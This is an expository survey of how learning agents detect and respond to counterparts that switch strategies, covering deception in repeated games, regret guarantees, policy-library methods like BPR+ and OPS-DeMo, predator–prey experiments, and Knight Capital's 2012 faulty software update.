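Adding probes to MDP-CL helped at both rates. But R-max# alone earned slightly less than MDP-CL without probes, so scheduled probing lost more reward than it gained unless the agent also compared models.

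The choice of τ matters just as much. In a bargaining test, a buyer valued an item at 10 and faced a seller that accepted only a price of 8. After 100 negotiations, the seller became willing to accept 6 from a buyer that waited. A buyer that kept offering 8 immediately would never discover the change. R-max, which does not retest, averaged 1.79 points per negotiation. R-max# averaged 2.16 with τ at 100, the moment of the switch, but did worse than R-max with τ at 60 (1.64) or 140 (1.75). With four seller strategies and random switching times, R-max# beat R-max on average, by 1.82 to 1.68.

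The same paper also includes a case in which detecting a switch had no benefit. The counterpart played mixtures of tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift and switched halfway through a 500-round prisoner's dilemma, but the best response stayed the same. In one of these matches, R-max averaged 2.91 points a round, while R-max# with τ at 100 averaged 2.37.

### Building trust in order to exploit it

A counterpart can also time its switch to do the most damage. Suppose it cooperates until the agent trusts it and then starts to defect. The agent keeps cooperating for d rounds before it responds, then defects for the remaining r rounds. From the switch onwards, the deceiver earns 5d + r points, whereas continued cooperation would have earned it 3(d + r). Deception earns more only if d is greater than r. If the agent responds quickly, deception therefore earns less than cooperation for most of a long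 game, but it can still earn more near the end.

An agent that tolerates some defections to avoid false alarms can also be exploited. For example, it might keep cooperating as long as at least eight of its counterpart's last ten moves were cooperative. The counterpart can then defect in every fifth round forever without triggering an alarm, because it stays exactly at the limit. It averages 3.4 points a round, while the agent averages 2.4.

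*In Trust We Survive* (2026) tests a learner that adjusts its cooperation according to a running level of trust. Its opponents include "Delayed-Defect" strategies, designed to exploit that trust. In games of 500 rounds, the learner lost some early rounds to exploitative opponents and then cooperated less as bad outcomes accumulated. It had the highest success rate in the tournament. But a game counted as a success if the average payoff exceeded 2.5 points a round, so this rate doesn't show how many points the learner lost to each deception.

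Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, measure how much a player can gain by deceiving a learner that responds only to how often the player has used each action, as in fictitious play. Their benchmark for honest play is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by using a fixed, publicly known mix of actions to which the other player gives its best response. The deception bonus is whatever the player can earn beyond that by varying its actions over time.

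In one of their games, the bonus can keep growing. The learner guesses which of two sides the deceiver will choose, winning a point from the deceiver if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. It can also decline to guess for a tiny sure gain. The deceiver alternates between the sides. Whenever one side has been played more often, the learner bets on it and the deceiver plays the other. When both have been played equally often, the learner declines to guess. The deceiver wins a point about every second round, whereas its best announced strategy earns nothing.

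A deceiver gets no bonus against this kind of learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The learner does better by defecting whatever it expects the deceiver to do, so it always defects, even after the deceiver has cooperated. The agents at risk are those that respond to past cooperation by cooperating, which are also the agents that can sustain cooperation with an honest partner.

In random games, Ahmadi and colleagues found that the average bonus was much larger when one player's gain was the other's loss than when the two players' payoffs were unrelated. In both cases it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They also prove that finding even an approximately optimal deception against a learner with unlimited memory is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. This gives learners little protection in small games, because with two actions the exact method takes time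 proportional to only the square of the number of rounds.

A deceiver that doesn't know how its victim learns can also probe to find out. If the victim's rule comes from a known list and involves no randomness, the deceiver can play a sequence of moves that two of the rules would answer differently, then eliminate any rule that doesn't match the response. For rules that involve randomness, Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that earns at least half the best possible payoff, minus a loss that becomes negligible in long games. The method assumes that the game has a blank move that clears the victim's memory. The prisoner's dilemma has no such move, so if a probe included a defection, a victim playing grim trigger would defect for the rest of the game.

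### Regret when the counterpart's behaviour is taken as given

Theorists judge learning methods by their regret, which is how much more some alternative would have earned than the agent did. Under a good guarantee, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The value of such a guarantee depends on which alternative the agent is compared with.

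External regret compares the agent's payoff with what the best single action, or the best fixed policy in a longer game, would have earned against the same moves by the counterpart. Swap regret is finer. For each action, it compares the agent's payoff with what the agent would have earned by using some other action every time it used that one. Low swap regret is a defence against deception. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that a strategic opponent facing such a learner can earn no more per round than its Stackelberg value, apart from an amount that becomes negligible. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient for this defence, because for any learner without it there is a game in which an opponent's gain from changing its play grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

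When the learner has only two actions, low external regret is enough for the same protection. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner with low external regret must eventually defect in almost every round, because defecting always earns more than cooperating against the same moves. Its protection from deception therefore comes from giving up cooperation. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that the counterpart would have moved differently if the learner had.

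DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, use a stricter comparison for counterparts that switch. In their model, the counterpart follows ℓ fixed policies one after another, and the agent knows neither the policies nor the times of the switches. Regret compares the agent with an oracle that knows both:

regret = Σ over phases of (length of phase × best average reward against that phase's policy) − total reward earned

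Their algorithm, TSMG, combines a change detector with Thompson sampling, a method that draws one guess at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. It works in epochs of at least L rounds:

1. It draws a guess about the counterpart's policy, giving likelier policies a higher chance.
2. It plays the best response to that guess for the whole epoch, while updating its beliefs from the counterpart's moves.
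3. It compares how often the counterpart chose each action in each situation during the last two epochs.
4. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, it discards what it has learnt and returns to its initial beliefs.

Over T rounds, the expected regret is at most on the order of ℓ + √(ℓT log(T log T)). This is close to the best possible, since no method can do better than about √(ℓT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, four policies (ℓ = 4) over 10,000 rounds would give a regret of about √40,000 = 200, or 0.02 per round when rewards range from 0 to 1. If the number of switches grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret approaches zero.

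TSMG's guarantee requires long phases, sizeable changes and a threshold within a range that depends on quantities the agent does not know. The proof also assumes that play keeps returning to every situation, which excludes the hidden switches described above. If a cooperating agent never sees how its counterpart responds to defection, TSMG has no observations of that response to compare.

In experiments lasting 100,000 rounds with six policies, TSMG's regret in the prisoner's dilemma grew roughly as the square root of time and stayed well below that of a version without change detection. But each epoch lasted at least 2,500 rounds, so a switch could go undetected for thousands of rounds. With two actions, detection also required the counterpart's probability of cooperating in some situation to change by more than 75 percentage points. The test switches were designed to be nearly that large,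 each moving 80% of the counterpart's weight from one standard strategy to another.

This kind of regret treats the sequence of policies as given. If an agent defects and thereby drives a tit-for-tat player to adopt always-defect, the oracle can earn only 1 point a round from then on. The regret stops growing even though the agent caused the loss.

TSMG also needs to see the counterpart's actions. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sees only situations and its own rewards, like the purchasing agent that saw only arrivals. Earlier work had shown that such an agent cannot achieve low external regret without a number of episodes that grows exponentially with their length. That work therefore used Nash-value regret, which compares the agent's payoff with what it could guarantee itself against any opponent. This measure leaves out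 anything more the agent could gain from an opponent that plays badly or means well.

Liu, Luo and colleagues use a stricter measure, empirical Nash-value regret, which takes the worst case only over policies the opponent actually used. If the opponent never changes, this equals external regret. If it does change, the measure can still be lenient. Suppose an opponent always cooperates for 50 rounds and always defects for another 50. Against the worse of these two policies, an agent can earn at most 1 point a round, so an agent that earned 100 points in total would have no empirical Nash-value regret. The oracle that DiGiovanni and Tewari use would have earned 300.

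The algorithm adapts without knowing how often the opponent will switch. It keeps an optimistic estimate of what each episode should earn and adds up the shortfalls. When the total exceeds what a fixed opponent could plausibly produce, at least one switch must have occurred, and the algorithm restarts. After a certain number of restarts, it tries a setting that tolerates more variation. Over K episodes, its regret is at most on the order of:

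min{ √K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK) }

L is the number of policy switches plus one, and C measures how far the opponent's policies differ from a single worst-case mix of them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, three switches in a million episodes give a bound of √(4 × 1,000,000) = 2,000. The earlier guarantee was on the order of K^(2/3), or 10,000, even against an opponent that never changed.

### Regret when the counterpart reacts

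It can be a mistake to take the counterpart's moves as given, for example when the counterpart plays tit-for-tat. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds earns 5 + 99 = 104 points. Its external regret is zero, because no other choices would have earned more against the same moves (one cooperation followed by 99 defections). An agent that cooperated throughout would have earned 300 points, but its external regret would be 200, because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500.

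Policy regret corrects this by taking into account how the counterpart would have responded to the alternative. For the agent that always defects, it is at least 300 − 104 = 196. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines it for opponents whose policy depends only on the learner's last m policies. Such an opponent settles into a steady response once the learner has kept one policy for m episodes. The definition compares the learner with a single fixed policy, so it leaves out the gains from changing policy at the right moment. The limit on memory also excludes grim trigger, which defects forever after the other player defects once.

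Loftin and Oliehoek use a similar measure, adaptive regret, and show that no learner can always keep it low over an endless game. This holds even if the partner is forgiving, meaning that its long-run response to any fixed strategy doesn't depend on earlier events. For any learning method, they construct a partner that takes longer and longer to settle, so the learner never finds out what each strategy would eventually earn. A partner using ordinary fictitious play behaves somewhat like this. If an agent has chosen one option 1,000 times, the partner needs to see the other option about 1,000 times before it follows. In a coordination game with three options and payoffs between 0 and 1, the unavoidable shortfall is close to 1/18 of a point per round, and it approaches one half as the number of options grows.

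*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions under which low regret becomes possible again. Its measure, Repeated Policy Regret, lets the opponents respond to the whole history and the alternative strategy change over time. The paper proves that low regret is possible only if the alternative does not change too quickly and both it and the opponents have imperfect memory.

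Limiting a player's memory to the last few rounds does not stop older moves from influencing its play, because the player can carry information forward in its own moves. Grim trigger, for example, needs to remember only one round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and otherwise defects. Once either player defects, grim trigger defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every later round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore require the influence of older moves to fade exponentially.

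They propose three algorithms. One needs a subroutine that solves a hard optimisation problem, and another minimises a weaker regret that considers only one changed decision at a time. The theorem for the weaker regret assumes that memory fades very fast. With two players, a difference in history can change the probability of any move by at most about one eighth, which excludes tit-for-tat because it switches from certain cooperation to certain defection. The third algorithm minimises the full regret directly if the opponents' policies change little in total, which allows a few abrupt switches in a long game. But the number of rounds needed to reach an average regret of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the regret takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

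None of these regret measures, including those that allow for the counterpart's reactions, counts the value of making the counterpart want a different strategy. They also measure totals over a long game, so an agent can satisfy any of the guarantees and still suffer heavy losses just after a switch.

### The maximin fallback

An agent that suspects a switch can limit those losses by falling back on its minimax policy, which guarantees it the maximin payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that policy is to defect in every round, because defecting always earns at least 1 point while cooperating can earn 0.

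How many points an agent loses by defecting every round depends on its counterpart's strategy. Against always-defect or always-cooperate, it loses nothing, because defecting is the best response. Against win-stay-lose-shift, defecting averages 3 points a round, the same as cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, it gives up 2 points in almost every round, and against grim trigger the loss is permanent.

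Suppose an agent has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat player when a false alarm makes it fall back to defecting for ten rounds. It earns 14 points in those rounds and nothing in the next, when it returns to cooperation. Eleven rounds of cooperation would have earned 33 points, so the agent loses 19 points by reacting to the false alarm. If the other player really has switched to always-defect, ten rounds of defecting earn the agent only 10 points more than continued cooperation would. The agent should therefore be about two-thirds sure of a hostile switch before it falls back.

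Some algorithms are permanently cautious. Minimax-Q learns a policy that is safe against the worst possible opponent, but Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that it does not find the best response when the opponent has other aims. According to DiGiovanni and Tewari, FAL-SG adapts to changing opponents and never averages much less than the maximin payoff, though it does not guarantee low regret. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent guaranteed only 1 point a round could still miss two-thirds of the payoff available with a tit-for-tat partner.

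Tit-for-tat itself is a fallback that loses less in this game. It earns nothing in a round only when the counterpart switches from cooperation to defection. The counterpart must cooperate again before it can repeat that switch, and tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the round when it does. Its total therefore never falls more than 1 point below the maximin guarantee, however long the game lasts. Against any of the cooperative strategies above, it continues to earn 3 points a round. However, it is vulnerable to noise, because one misread move can make two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, which earns each an average of 2.5 points a round.

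## Recognising a known strategy after a switch in predator–prey games

An agent should need its fallback policy for less time if its counterpart returns to a strategy the agent has met before. DriftER could not benefit from this because it discarded its model at every alarm. An agent can instead keep a policy library, which holds a model of each known strategy and a response trained against it. After a switch, the agent only has to recognise which stored strategy fits before using the matching response.

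Predator–prey games are a common test of whether an agent can recognise a known strategy after another agent switches to it. Agents chase targets on a grid, and each must infer from its partners' moves which targets they are chasing. A partner may switch targets mid-chase, leaving little time to relearn its behaviour.

### Updating beliefs from rewards

BPR+, the method that Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) propose in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, extends Bayesian policy reuse, which helps a single agent to recognise which of several known tasks it faces. In BPR+, the counterpart's possible strategies take the place of the tasks. For each stored strategy τ and each response π, the agent keeps a performance model, P(r|τ,π), which gives the probability of each reward r when it plays π against τ. It also keeps a belief β(τ), the probability that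 the counterpart is now using τ. After each reward, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new β(τ) = P(r|τ,π) β(τ) / Σ_τ′ P(r|τ′,π) β(τ′)

It then picks the response with the best chance of beating the average reward it currently expects.

Suppose an agent has stored tit-for-tat and always-defect and considers them equally likely at first. It then cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for 50 rounds. In its performance models, which allow for some noise, cooperating earns 3 points with probability 95% and nothing with probability 5% against tit-for-tat, and the reverse against always-defect. Each reward of 3 multiplies the odds in favour of tit-for-tat by 19, and each reward of 0 divides them by 19. If the counterpart now switches to always-defect, it will take 50 rounds of defection before the agent considers the two strategies equally likely again.

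BPR+ prevents this by keeping every belief above a small minimum, which does the same job as the reset in CUSUM. With a minimum of 0.1%, three defections in a row raise the belief in always-defect to 1.9%, then 27%, then 87%.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested BPR+ in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector earned 4 points instead of 5. The agent had models of tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and always-defect, and its opponent switched between two of them halfway through 100 rounds. When the opponent went from tit-for-tat to always-defect, BPR+ detected the switch within three rounds. A priori MDP-CL, a rival method that also knew all three strategies, took more than 30. It moved at random until one strategy matched its observations perfectly, whereas BPR+ kept using its stored responses while it identified the opponent.

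The table gives average points per round for three of the six switches and for all six together.

| Opponent's switch | Perfect response | BPR+ | BPR+ without probes | A priori MDP-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat to always-defect | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| Always-defect to tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Tit-for-tat to win-stay-lose-shift | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.81 |
| Average over six switches | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

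Having a library does not prevent shadowing. Without probes, BPR+ never detected the switch from always-defect to tit-for-tat and earned about 1 point a round throughout. Probing raised its average in that match by 0.68 points a round and lowered it by no more than 0.05 in the other matches.

Some mistakes did no damage. BPR+ sometimes mistook win-stay-lose-shift for tit-for-tat but still earned the maximum, because cooperating was the right response to either.

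### When no stored strategy fits

The beliefs always add up to 100%, so Bayes' rule will favour some stored strategy even when the counterpart is doing something new. BPR+ therefore also checks whether any stored strategy explains the recent rewards. For each stored strategy, it averages the probabilities that the strategy assigned to the last n rewards. If the average is below a threshold ρ for every stored strategy, the agent learns the counterpart's new strategy and a best response to it, much as MDP-CL does. It then simulates the new response against the old strategies and the old responses against the new strategy to fill in the missing performance models. Like DriftER, it assumes that the counterpart won't switch again during the learning phase.

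In one test, a BPR+ agent knew only tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift when its opponent switched to always-defect at round 100. The agent had learnt the new strategy by about round 160. When the opponent returned to always-defect at round 300, the agent found the right response in about three rounds. Moving at random against always-defect scores half a point less per round than defecting, so 60 rounds of random exploration would lose about 30 points, compared with 3 points for three rounds of mistaken cooperation.

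The overall gains were smaller in longer games of 2,000 rounds, where the opponent picked a strategy at random every 200 rounds. Starting with an empty library, BPR+ averaged 2.17 points a round, against 2.11 for a priori MDP-CL and 2.32 for a perfect response. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues, 2016) reports 2.24, 2.18 and 2.53 when all three strategies were stored from the start. Both papers call the lead of 0.06 points statistically significant, but given the reported standard deviations, it is only about one and a half standard errors if the 100 games were independent. A perfect response also scored differently in the two sets of games, so comparing them does not show how much a full library helps.

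The test for new strategies was also unusually well suited to these opponents, whose strategies involve no randomness. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues chose its settings, ρ = 0.8 and n = 7, by experimenting against them. The supplier's agent from the first section accepts 80% of offers at €80, so even a perfect model of it would give the observed answer an average probability of only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is below ρ. At these settings, a buyer using BPR+ would keep concluding that an unchanged supplier's agent had adopted an unknown strategy.

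Rewards can also fail to identify a strategy that is in the library. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, describe a cooperative task in which any mismatch between two partners' policies earns nothing. A reward of zero then rules out the strategy that the agent was responding to, but leaves the others equally likely. With ten stored strategies, an agent that tries the remaining responses in random order will waste five episodes on average after each switch. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the reward-based belief by a second belief, based on how closely the other agent's recent actions match each stored strategy. When no stored strategy fits, their agent learns a new response, starting from a network that combines its existing ones. However, it changes its response only between episodes, so it cannot adjust in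 time when a partner changes target during a chase.

### Recognition from actions alone

The Switching Agent Model (SAM), introduced by Everett in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracks how far an opponent's actions depart from the policy the agent attributes to it. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* builds on SAM with the Online Policy Switch-Detection Model (OPS-DeMo). OPS-DeMo adapts the idea to policies that involve chance and specifies how to discount ordinary errors and how to choose the next response, two steps that were vague in SAM.

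OPS-DeMo compares each action's predicted probability with what happened, counting the chosen action as 1 and all others as 0, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences as the error. If the chosen action had predicted probability p, it contributes 1 − p to the sum and the other actions together contribute another 1 − p, so the error is 1 − p.

Even a correct model produces errors when the counterpart acts partly at random. While the counterpart follows the assumed policy, the average error is:

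e_same = Σ p(1 − p)

To estimate the error after a switch, OPS-DeMo assumes that the counterpart now picks each of its n actions equally often. This gives e_switch = (n − 1)/n, whatever the old policy was. Before adding each error to a running total, the method subtracts a decay that lies between the two averages:

decay = α e_same + (1 − α) e_switch

The total then tends to fall while the model is right and to rise after a switch to random play. The strictness α sets how close the decay is to the normal error. A high α makes the total rise faster after a switch, but also makes false alarms more likely. At α = 1, the total would not tend to fall, and chance alone would eventually set off an alarm.

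After each action, OPS-DeMo does the following:

1. For every stored policy, it adds the new error to that policy's running total and subtracts the decay.
2. It keeps each total between zero and a threshold.
3. If the total of the policy it currently assumes has reached the threshold, it declares a switch. It adopts the stored policy with the lowest total and halves that total, which makes another immediate switch less likely.
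4. It plays the response trained against the policy it now assumes.

The upper and lower limits keep the totals responsive. A stored policy's total never exceeds the threshold, however long the counterpart has gone without using that policy, so the total can fall again quickly when the counterpart returns to it. The method needs no record of past actions.

### A switch that lowers the error

An agent that changes policy usually switches to another definite policy rather than to random play. Suppose the assumed policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The normal error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the assumed error after a switch is 2/3, or about 0.67. With α at 0.9, the decay is 0.553. The table shows how the running total changes under several new policies.

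| What the counterpart now does | Average error | Average change in the total per action |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old policy | 0.54 | −0.013 |
| Acts uniformly at random | 0.67 | +0.114 |
| Always takes the third action | 0.90 | +0.347 |
| Always takes the second action | 0.70 | +0.147 |
| Always takes the first action | 0.40 | −0.153 |

If the counterpart always takes the first action, the total falls faster than it did before the switch, so OPS-DeMo will miss the change. No value of α prevents this, because the decay always lies between 0.54 and 0.67. In general, the average error after a switch to a policy with probabilities q is Σ q(1 − p), which is low whenever the new policy favours actions that were already likely. For example, if a supplier's agent went from accepting 60% of offers at some price to accepting all of them, it would fit the buyer's old model of it better than before,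 even though the buyer could now try offering less.

Storing the new policy in the library would not help OPS-DeMo detect the switch. OPS-DeMo looks for a replacement only when the old policy's running total reaches the threshold, and that total would drop to zero, as would the new policy's. A direct comparison of the two policies would find the switch. Each first action is 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as likely under the new policy as under the old, which adds 0.51 to a CUSUM. With the threshold of 9.2 from the purchasing example, the alarm would come after about 18 actions. A Bayesian belief based on actions would shift in the same way.

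OPS-DeMo also cannot detect when an agent switches away from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. Measured against such a policy, every action has the same error, which equals the decay, so the running total never changes. The paper leaves such policies to future work.

### Two predators and two prey

The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with two predators and two prey that moved at random. The predators earned 100 points if each caught a different prey at the same time, and lost a point for each step without a prey next to them and for each collision. An episode lasted at most 40 steps. Predator B chased one prey at a time and switched to the other every 100 steps. It did not tell Predator A about the switches, but A could see B's actions.

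Predator A had a stored model of each of B's two policies and a response to each. The researchers trained these responses with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they used PPO to train a single policy against a partner that switched every 100 steps. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes each, Predator A averaged 90.0 points per episode with OPS-DeMo and 60.1 with the single policy. The standard deviation was lower with OPS-DeMo (18.8 versus 53.0) because the predators ran out of time before catching both prey less often.

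The comparison favours OPS-DeMo because the single policy chose each move from the current positions alone, so it could not infer B's target from B's recent moves. The 30-point gap therefore combines the benefit of remembering B's actions with the benefit of OPS-DeMo's particular way of using them. Testing a single policy with memory would have separated the two. The paper excludes BPR+ and its successor as unsuited to environments without regular episodes, and SAM because its decay rule was undefined.

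With only two stored policies, recognising the new one after an alarm was also trivial, since it had to be the other one. When B changed target, its moves usually became unlikely under the old policy, unless both prey lay in the same direction. The experiment did not include a switch that lowers the error.

### Teammates that change target

Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, tested recognition with six possible targets. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on a plan first. According to Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, most methods assume that a teammate belongs to one of several known types and never changes type. For each type, an agent using such a method multiplies the probabilities that the type assigns to the teammate's actions, so after a switch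 the teammate's earlier actions still count against the new type, as in the prisoner's dilemma example above.

Ravula and colleagues keep this calculation but reset it whenever their detector, ConvCPD, finds a switch. ConvCPD starts from a grid with one row per type and one column per time step. Each cell holds the probability that the type would have produced the action seen at that step. The high values tend to lie along one row while a teammate keeps one type, then move to another row after a switch. A convolutional neural network, the kind often used to recognise images, learns to spot this change from simulated examples. With six types, it chooses among 31 answers, which are the 30 possible switches from one type to another and no switch.

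In the experiment, two predators had to capture the same one of six stationary prey. A predator that began a capture could not move again, so a wrong guess about its partner's target could end the attempt. The teammate's moves were so noisy that, by the paper's formula, it took the planned step towards its prey only about 59% of the time when four other moves were available. The table shows how often ConvCPD was right for different window lengths, and its typical error in estimating when the switch happened (the square root of the published mean squared error).

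| Steps in the window | Correct answers | Typical timing error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 72% | 1.5 |
| 14 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 22% | 2.0 |

The longer window delays detection, which the table does not show. ConvCPD looks for a switch at the centre of its window, so with 20 steps it reports one about 10 steps late. Even so, the team finished fastest with the 20-step window, averaged over 150 trials, because the greater accuracy outweighed the delay. With 14 or 10 steps, it took longer than a team whose agent never considered that its partner might switch. A wrong answer makes the agent discard good evidence and perhaps head towards the wrong prey. The short windows also slowed the team when the teammate never changed target, whereas the 20-step window did no measurable harm.

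An established Bayesian change detector performed worst of the methods tested with the switching teammate. Ravula and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that all observations between two switches follow one fixed distribution. But a predator's mix of actions changes with its position even while its target stays the same. ConvCPD avoids this problem by assessing how well each type explains each action in the situation where it occurred.

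ConvCPD depends heavily on its library. Adding a seventh type would raise the number of possible answers from 31 to 43 and require new training. The training examples also contained at most one switch per window, so the results are little evidence of how it handles a teammate that switches type twice within 20 steps. Mirsky and colleagues describe a simpler alternative that uses no detector and lets all beliefs decay gradually towards their starting values, though this also loses good evidence.

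### The right name and the wrong response

In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) found that playing the response trained against a recognised strategy is sometimes a mistake. All these methods assume that an agent should play that response. In the study, two pursuers hunted an evader among obstacles on a 25 × 25 grid, where they often lost sight of it. The evader used one of nine policies of increasing sophistication, and the pursuers had a trained response to each. When used from the start of a chase, the matching response had a win rate 32% higher than the others on average.

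One approach identified the most likely evader at every step and played the matching response from a set of nine. A second approach learnt by reinforcement which of the nine to choose at each step, without having to identify the evader. The second approach earned 11.2% more than the better of two identification methods, although late in the chase it chose the matching response no more often than chance.

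Responding only to the most likely opponent can be a mistake, because that opponent may still have a probability below 50%. Suppose an agent gives three opponents probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The best response to the first earns 10 points against it and nothing against the others, for an average of 4. A response that earns 6 points against all three would be better, even if it is not the best response to any of them. BPR+ allows for this by weighing every stored strategy when it chooses a response, but OPS-DeMo responds only to the best-fitting policy.

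The other reason is that a matching response can work poorly when pursuers adopt it partway through a chase. Kalanther and colleagues let the pursuers play for a while before telling them the evader's true policy, and the pursuers then used the matching response. The later they learned the policy, the worse they did, and after a long enough delay they did worse than the method that never identified the evader. Each response had trained on chases it controlled from the start, so it did poorly from positions that other responses had led to. An agent that detects a switch halfway through a chase faces much the same problem. But the evader never changed policy during a chase in these experiments, so the size of the effect after a real switch is unknown.

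### Opponents outside the library

Stored experience can help with strangers if they resemble earlier partners. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) tested PLASTIC, which reuses models or policies from past teammates, with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot football. An agent can also predict something more general than a full strategy. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained a model to predict where an opponent competing for food was heading. The advantage carried over to a food-seeking opponent the learner had never met, but disappeared against one that pursued the learner itself. These tests measure how well an agent handles an unfamiliar opponent, not whether it notices that a familiar one has changed.

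Another way to model an unknown strategy is to have a language model write it as code. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a language-model agent revises its own strategy over five rounds of 30 simulated games. It sees the rules alone, a reconstruction of its opponent's code based on observed behaviour, or the real code. The opponent's code never changes, so this benchmark does not test unannounced switches either.

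Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) did test them in *Epistemic Social Learning*. Their learner, ESL, keeps three prototypes rather than a fixed library. Each prototype is a set of probabilities for the available actions, and ESL adjusts them during play while also updating its beliefs about which one each opponent is following. In 12 games with three actions per player, it faced three opponents that switched every 200 rounds and had a 1% chance of switching in any other round. The researchers measured regret after each switch, meaning the points lost relative to a best response to the opponent's true new behaviour. ESL's total regret averaged 163.0, compared with 187.1 for another method that learns its prototypes during play and 203.6 for one that keeps them fixed.

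A fourth method kept its prototypes fixed but explicitly allowed for switches. It predicted the opponents' actions better than the others did, yet had the highest regret, at 207.8. Better predictions help only when they improve the choice of action. In a separate test, small changes in an opponent's behaviour altered the best response in 5 of 36 conditions, and large changes did so in 26. ESL's advantage was clearest after the large changes.

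The fixed prototypes in the fourth method were random, so the result does not show that ESL would beat a library of strategies the agent had faced. ESL's prototypes are also much simpler than the strategies in BPR+'s library. Each prototype gives every action a probability that does not depend on the previous move, so none can represent tit-for-tat.

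## Knight Capital's faulty software update of 1 August 2012

A real update can be messier than the switches from one strategy to another in the predator–prey experiments. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had new trading software on seven of its eight servers, while the eighth began running a function that the firm had abandoned in 2003. The old function no longer worked properly, so even a complete library of Knight's past behaviour would not have contained a match. In about 45 minutes, Knight built up unwanted positions that cost it more than $460 million.

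The fullest account of the faulty update is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against Knight by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How one server went wrong

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. At least 1% of the national total went through its automated router, SMARS, which took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. The fault in SMARS built up over nine years:

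1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for retail investors. The code reused a flag, a yes/no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg.
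4. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages. A technician missed the eighth server, and no rule required a colleague to check.
5. On 1 August, the exchange's program began. Flagged orders activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

The staged installation gave little protection because the program that used the new code started on a single morning, with all eight servers in use.

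The eighth server kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning.

### A check that only Knight could make

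The 212 customer orders produced four million executions, or about 19,000 per order. The average execution was for about 100 shares, so each small order led to trades in nearly 1.9 million shares. Averaged over the 45 minutes, each order produced seven executions a second. At that pace, a router filling a 500-share order would exceed the order's size in less than a second.

Comparing the shares traded with the shares ordered would therefore have exposed the fault almost immediately. This check avoids the usual trade-off between false alarms and delay, because a working router never buys more than the customer ordered. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. Nobody outside Knight could make the comparison, because other traders did not see the customers' orders.

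A position limit would have worked nearly as fast. The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million. The account grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, a rate that would exceed the limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight also capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

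### Alarms without action

A short detection delay helps only if the alarm reaches someone who can act on it. Knight's first warnings came before the market opened. The company received some flagged orders for early trading, and from 8:01 an internal system sent e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 by the opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not review them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

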